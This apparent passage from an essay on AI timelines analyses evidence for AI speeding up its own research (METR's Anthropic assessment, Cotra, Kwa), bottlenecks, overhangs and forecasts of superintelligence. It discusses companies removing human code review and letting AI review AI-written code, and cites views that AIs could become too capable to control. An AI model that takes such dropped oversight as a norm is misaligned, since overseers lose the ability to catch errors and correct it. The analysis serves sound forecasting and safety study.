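The possibility of a shared advance has brought the joint date forward by about three years, although the forecast for each requirement has not changed. The five waits are alike, so the shared advance has a one-in-five chance of arriving after all four separate advances. In the other four-fifths of cases, it completes the set.

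| Share of each requirement's rate that comes from the shared advance | Joint median |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6 years |
| A quarter | 9.4 years |
| Half | 7.4 years |
| Three-quarters | 5.3 years |
| All | 4.0 years |

The gain is much smaller if the shared advance misses even one requirement. Suppose it solves three of the four requirements but doesn't help with physical grounding, which keeps its independent median of 4 years. The joint median is then 9.2 years, only 1.4 years earlier than with no shared advance.

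A forecaster who had never considered the shared advance should also revise her separate forecasts. If she adds it to the original rates, the median for each requirement falls from 4 to 2.7 years, and the joint median falls to 5.9 years.

Automated research would probably speed up work on the requirements rather than meet them all at once. Suppose it arrives after two years and triples the rate of progress. If it does this for all four requirements, the remaining 8.6 years of the joint median shrink to 2.9, for a total of 4.9 years. If it triples progress only on learning and checking, the joint median is 7.7 years. Even if it solved those two instantly, the other two would keep the median at 7.1 years. Its effect on the date therefore depends heavily on how much it speeds up work on chips and physical experiments, where software research helps least.

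### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Fully automated AI research doesn't exist yet, but AI already seems to be speeding up research done by people. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. They examined unreleased models' test scores, training compute figures and Anthropic's own forecasts, and interviewed employees.

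The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

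METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

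So far AI has mostly acted as an assistant. METR found that it can't yet make major advances in the core of model training without human help, although Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's researchers see early signs that it soon could. One researcher told METR that people had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", as quoted by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit with a podcast about AI risk.

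METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

### How far to trust the measurement

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

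The public evidence is also consistent with a smaller speedup. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gives 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests. Toby Ord also estimates about 1.4, using a different method. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks the model Mythos made a one-off jump because its training run was much larger, and that the underlying trend is less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR's conclusion doesn't rest mainly on the scores. That may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it.

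Anthropic has since supported the conclusion. Its policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of overall progress. According to 80,000 Hours, the company says in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it has crossed that threshold, whereas in August it had estimated a speedup of less than twofold. A company selling shares has a reason to advertise rapid progress, but this announcement also works against Anthropic's interests, because it had promised to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it crossed the threshold.

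The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it provides little evidence about work that nobody knows how to grade. It could rise twice as fast with no progress on continual learning or physical grounding. METR's search for bottlenecks covered compute but not slow physical experiments. The index can also miss progress; for example, mathematics scores have hardly accelerated even though AI has begun solving famous open problems. METR's result is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up software research, but much weaker evidence that AI is meeting all four requirements.

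### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the factor at about ten. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from two sources of progress, larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles to four units while training runs still contribute one, algorithms have to contribute three, so their pace has tripled. If algorithms had originally contributed two-thirds of progress, they would need to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra isn't sure how large the speedup is or how much of it comes from AI, so she uses a range of 2 to 3.

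Better algorithms in turn need both research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives these equal weight in the Cobb–Douglas formula, so if compute is fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Finding improvements 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The company could maintain its old pace as discoveries became harder because it kept hiring people and buying chips. Sustaining a faster pace requires labour to grow faster too, so after several months the speedup has to be larger than it was at the start. With this adjustment, Cotra estimates that the speedup has to be roughly tenfold, though she thinks a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

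Her figure means that it is as if every researcher had ten working days in each calendar day. Giving each researcher nine assistants would rarely have the same effect, because ten people take time to coordinate and often have to wait for one another.

In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had reached a lower figure by looking at code (Kwa 2026). He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives a labour speedup of √8, or about 2.8. He guesses that research as a whole will double in speed when labour is about 3.5 times as fast.

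Much of the difference between 3.5 and 10 arises because Kwa's figure is for doubling research output, while Cotra's is for doubling overall progress. Part of overall progress comes from larger training runs that AI hasn't sped up, so algorithms have to advance more than twice as fast to make up for it. Labour has a weight of 0.55 in the formula Kwa cites, so making algorithms advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast requires labour to be 5 to 7 times as fast. Cotra's allowance for harder discoveries would raise the figure further.

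Her estimate also assumes that the pace really doubled. If the true speedup is Ord's 1.4, and algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, algorithms only have to advance 1.8 times as fast. With Cotra's equal weights, that takes about 3.2 times the labour at the start.

Informal polls of Anthropic's employees seem to support the higher figure, but there is good reason not to count them as independent support for Cotra. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In METR's 2025 trial, as Kwa recalls, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower,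 though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If AI makes a share p of the original work s times as fast, and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work go ten times as fast. Those 90 days become 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days, which is only 5.3 times as fast. The work that AI didn't speed up grows from a tenth of the total time to more than half.

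| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

The limits in the last column are the same as in METR's simpler model.

Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup of researchers seems surprising. If AI left more than a tenth of their former work untouched, they couldn't become ten times as fast even if it did the rest instantly. Many people spend more than a tenth of an eight-hour day, or 48 minutes, in meetings.

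However, the law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. The researcher's remark about trying ten ideas on Claude suggests they don't. Someone who can test ten ideas in an afternoon doesn't need to spend a week deciding which one to test, so quick experiments partly replace careful judgement. They can't replace it entirely, because testing ten ideas that each need a large training run would still take ten times the compute of testing one.

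Kwa's analysis gives a reason to think some replacement has taken place. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Either researchers have found uses for code that need less of their other work, or much of the extra code isn't worth much. Kwa allows for the second possibility, since AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, and people may ask for convenient tools that add little to their research. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, which he calls a sketchy estimate, the labour speedup falls to around two.

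### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that machine intelligence will grow rapidly. AI depends on improvements in search, computation, storage and other areas, each with many components of its own. He argues that if any essential component is hard to speed up, overall progress will be much slower than progress in the other components suggests. On this view, removing one bottleneck would mainly leave progress limited by the next.

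A common reply is that the components can often replace one another. Developers who run short of data can design algorithms that need less of it, or use compute to generate more. If they run short of ideas for algorithms, they can train larger models. Progress in chips and algorithms also comes from many small improvements, so one failure seldom stops the rest. A shortage of data is probably harder to get around, since generated data helps only if it contains something worth learning.

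Thorstad is right that speeding up one component doesn't ensure that the others will follow. His argument is strongest against an advance in a single area, such as faster storage. Automated research could work on each new software bottleneck as it appeared, so a long list of such bottlenecks wouldn't slow it in the way he describes. Automated research would be much less effective against a shortage of chips.

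His argument also doesn't show how soon a bottleneck would slow progress. If 1% of AI research could not be automated, researchers could still become almost a hundred times as fast before they reached the limit, which might be enough to produce a superintelligence first. But bottlenecks could also slow progress much earlier. If people still had to do half of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is slight evidence against such an early slowdown in the coming year, but little evidence about 2030.

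### When review becomes the limit

Evidence from ordinary software development supports the view that speeding up one stage exposes a limit in another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) follows a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people normally review before they join a shared program, rose, but the time available to review them didn't. Changes written by AI received about 9% more comments from human reviewers and took 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

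The company let more changes through without human review rather than reviewing faster. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The damage seems small, at least in the short term. AI-written changes were larger than others but just as likely to be accepted. Requests to undo earlier changes rose 1.4-fold per developer, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all requests. But programmers can only undo mistakes that somebody has noticed, and with less human review they may notice fewer.

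Review may be less of a limit in AI research, because an AI company can use an improved training program as soon as tests show that it works. Even there, code has grown faster than progress. Anthropic reported 8 times as much code, but its index of progress rises only about twice as fast as before. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and a line of code isn't a unit of research.

Human review is also a limit that companies can choose to remove. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports similar shortages of reviewers across organisations, and describes a dispute between people who think review is holding AI back and people who want a human to remain responsible at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". An AI company could do the same with its research code and go faster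 immediately. But if the AI that writes a training program and the AI that reviews it both miss the same mistake, the company may not find it until after training the next model, or may never find it.

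## What joint requirements imply for the speed of takeoff

If superintelligence requires several inputs together, one missing input could keep progress in the others from having its full effect. Forecasters call this accumulated progress an overhang. Similarly, when a company stops requiring human review, every change that was waiting for a reviewer can go ahead at once. The missing input delays superintelligence, but the overhang can make takeoff faster once that input arrives.

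### A worked example of an overhang

Suppose AI progress depends on four inputs that each start at 1. Three double every year for four years and reach 16, while the fourth stays at 1. Then the fourth catches up.

If progress needs the inputs in fixed proportions, output equals the smallest of them. It stays at 1 for four years and then jumps to 16. If the inputs can partly replace each other, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, output after four years is already

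(16 × 16 × 16 × 1)^(1/4) = 8

and the last input only doubles it. An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 gives a result in between:

| | Three growing inputs | Output, fixed proportions | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 year | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| After 2 years | 4 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| After 3 years | 8 | 1 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| After 4 years | 16 | 1 | 3.4 | 8 |
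| Last input catches up | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Size of the final jump | | 16× | 4.8× | 2× |

Suppose AI is at human level when output reaches 2 and superintelligent when it reaches 16. If all four inputs double every year, AI passes these levels after one year and four years, so takeoff lasts three years. If the inputs are needed in fixed proportions and one stays at 1 for six years, AI passes both levels on the day that input catches up with the others. Takeoff is then instantaneous, although superintelligence arrives two years later than in the first case.

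With a Cobb–Douglas production function, output passes 2 after 16 months and 16 after five years and four months, so takeoff lasts four years. Output reaches both levels before the missing input has changed, so that input was not strictly necessary for takeoff.

A sudden jump also depends on how quickly the last input can catch up. If that input starts to double once a year, output under fixed proportions rises with it and takes another four years to go from 1 to 16. The wait then delays takeoff without making it faster. Continual learning could plausibly catch up quickly, because a company that found the right method could use it on chips it already owned, although the gradual progress that Patel forecast in December 2025 would leave much less room for a jump. Other inputs would catch up more slowly, because chip factories and power plants take years to build and some physical experiments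 would still take a long time to run.

### When requirements fall one at a time

The example assumes that all useful work needs all four inputs. But suppose mathematics needs only compute and reliable checks, office work needs those two plus continual learning, and running a laboratory needs all four, including physical grounding. If developers have what they need for mathematics in 2026, for office work in 2029 and for laboratories in 2033, AI overtakes the best mathematicians seven years before the best experimenters. The world would then go through a series of changes, each of which might be sudden within its profession.

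How sudden takeoff looks therefore depends on how much AI can do when only some of the requirements are met. In the earlier illustration with four independent requirements, researchers meet the first, on average, more than ten years before the last. The changes AI brings are spread over that period if each requirement makes some new kind of work possible, but they all come at the end if no requirement is useful without the others.

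Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that AI is already superhuman in some narrow fields, such as games and, increasingly, the most formal parts of mathematics. Work in these fields is easy to check and needs no contact with the physical world. In other fields, he points out, models still struggle to learn from ongoing experience.

Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might become much better at improving its own algorithms without becoming much better at most work in the economy. It might also become very good at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, in which case even AI research would soon slow down again.

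If AI research is one of the first kinds of work AI can take over, an uneven takeoff could still speed up sharply. The automated researchers could work on whichever requirements were still missing, though they would find a learning method sooner than they could build a power plant.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

An overhang produces one jump, after which progress returns to the pace set by its inputs. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

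Cunningham and colleagues express this with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let ε be the elasticity of the rate of new improvements with respect to A. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε > 1

with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

Suppose A has quadrupled. To keep growing by the same percentage each year, it now needs to gain four times as much per year. If ε is 0.5, the yearly gain has only doubled, so percentage growth has halved. If ε is 1.5, the yearly gain has risen eightfold, so percentage growth has doubled.

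When ε is 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and when ε is 1.5, it takes about 0.7 times as long. In the second case, if the first doubling took a year, all the later ones together would take another 2.4 years, and A would then be infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In reality, ε would fall as some input ran short. Cunningham and colleagues expect ε to change over time, so AI progress could sustain its own acceleration for a while and then slow down.

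In their model, ε has two parts:

ε = effect of past ideas on new ones + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research)

If ideas are getting harder to find, the effect of past ideas has to be below 1. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where growth has depended on ever more research effort. The product in brackets is the extra feedback from AI. For example, if past ideas contribute 0.4 and the two effects in brackets are 0.8 and 0.5, ε is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, and the acceleration fades. If AI's effect on research rises from 0.5 to 1, ε becomes 1.2 and the acceleration sustains itself.

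The two effects in brackets are multiplied, so a bottleneck at either stage weakens the whole loop. If researchers have no chips for experiments, cleverer AI hardly speeds up research, and good algorithms can't make up for the shortage. For the same reason, fully automating AI research would not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion in this model, because the returns to research must also be high enough. The mathematician I. J. Good made a stronger claim in 1965, that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

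A loop that falls short of 1 can still make progress much faster. If staff and chips grow steadily, this kind of model gives a long-run growth rate for A proportional to

1 / (1 − ε)

Raising ε from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the pace of AI progress, so a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic doesn't prove that the acceleration has become self-sustaining.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues quantify this condition using Epoch AI's index of AI ability. They find that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From the speedups engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 15% gain compounds to a factor of 4, and a 9% gain to a factor of 2.4. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself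 but is getting stronger, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham's measure, 15% against 9%, it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but such a wide gap suggests the public data don't settle how far short the loop falls.

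Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's data on how its models perform in the company's own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. If failures were independent, an AI would complete ten such tasks in a row, without retrying any, about 22% of the time. By comparison, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos could do 80% of the coding tasks in METR's tests that take people three hours.

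Naam's November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's results would predict.

Naam's data is good evidence that research won't be handed over to AI soon, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop. A researcher who corrects an AI every 15 minutes may still get much more done than one who works alone. METR found a large speedup at Anthropic while AI was acting mostly as an assistant. Naam's data comes from OpenAI and Google, and Naam says Anthropic has not released such detailed data.

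### What METR's findings change

Cunningham and colleagues say they most need to know three things: how fast algorithms are improving inside AI companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to research. METR's assessment bears on the first and third, suggesting that algorithms are improving faster than before and that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. How the companies divide their research spending is still not public.

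METR's work is a partial update by some of the people who worked on the September paper, not an independent check. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill among the METR report's four authors, and both worked on the September paper.

A rough calculation suggests that the loop has not yet passed the threshold. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. Suppose AI has made research labour ten times as productive, as Cotra estimates, and that the whole gain came within the past year. Productivity would then have risen by about 8% per point, no more than in September's estimate. To average 15% per point, it would have had to rise almost sixtyfold.

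But Lifland and colleagues infer that each new point has lately been adding more to the speed of research than the one before. If so, the latest points could be above the threshold while the year's average is below it. Anthropic's supply of chips has also been multiplying, so its record can't show how fast progress would be with a fixed supply.

### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues published their "Q3.5" update five days after METR's report. They estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, even using the most aggressive version of their model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November.

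All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would make it a superintelligence by the plain definition. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

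They reach the date for the researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each index point | July or December 2027 |
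| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of these methods use the same evidence from Anthropic. The February date is also fragile. It comes from the small minority of simulations that matched METR's estimate, and because so few matched, the model may be wrong in ways that discarding the other runs doesn't fix. The team looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no strong conclusion. When the team also required the speedup from AI to have been 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

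Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a lower probability for a more demanding milestone. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe a 1/3" if developers do not slow down. He means systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

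Paul Christiano thinks the world could get ten years of AI progress in one, and Mowshowitz quotes his reasons in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano argues that AI is automating its own development, which could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of research labour. He was also impressed by recent results in mathematics and computer science, and by evidence that the pace of progress had roughly doubled "even including the effects of diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks". He doesn't expect a lack of physical experience to prevent such fast progress, since he thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to control.

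In his response to the forecasts, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 even without a slowdown. He is cautious mainly because small differences in acceleration compound each month and lead to very different dates. In *AI #194*, he advises readers to prepare both for drastic change in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

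In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. This is their main disagreement, though both think the difference is not huge. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data among the possible bottlenecks, citing work by Erdil.

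### Expert panels

Larger groups of experts have given much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median arrival year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Combining the experts' median answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%).

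Part of the difference comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The occupation hardest for AI to master therefore sets the date, as the last requirement does under the latest-date rule. A superhuman AI researcher needs to master only one occupation. But the definition can't explain the whole difference, because Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

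The survey also came before METR's report and the mathematical results of the autumn, and such forecasts can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the median of 2047 in the survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier than the median in the previous survey, conducted only a year before. They add that prediction markets and compute-based models gave central estimates in the 2030s. Still, people with the same training and the same data often disagree greatly about AGI, so newer evidence alone would probably not make the forecasts agree.

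| Forecast | Milestone | Chance or date | Assumption about a slowdown | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Research taste |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Automating AI research |
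| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year | Developers do not slow down | None certain to prevent it within a year |
| Mowshowitz | AI replaces all human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | A slowdown would make it later | None singled out |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Not specified | Possibly data |
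| Naam | Self-sustaining improvement | No date | Not specified | Diminishing returns and unreliable work on real tasks |
| Expert panel | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Not specified | Whichever job is hardest |

None of the short forecasts assumes a separate wait for each of the four requirements. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate research first, then to do everything else that experts can do within months. For that to happen, either white-collar work must not need the missing requirements, or large numbers of AI researchers must be able to supply them almost at once. Naam gives more weight to weaknesses that might remain even as benchmark scores improve, such as poor learning from experience.

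### A slowdown can create an overhang

Forecasts that assume no slowdown need to be adjusted for the chance of one before they are used to predict what will actually happen. If a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, her overall forecast is 45%. The adjustment matters because Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause, and Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

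A slowdown could also change the speed of takeoff. In the worked example, if companies stopped improving algorithms but kept buying chips, algorithms would become the missing input. Each year of waiting would then double the later jump under fixed proportions, but increase it by only about 19% under Cobb–Douglas, where the other inputs would already have had most of their effect.

Algorithms would take time to catch up after a pause, because researchers would still have to discover the improvements they had missed. But they would have more chips for experiments, and some of the discoveries might be easy. A pause that also limited the growth in chips would leave a smaller backlog, but it would be harder to arrange because chip makers, power companies and other countries would have to take part, as well as a few AI developers.
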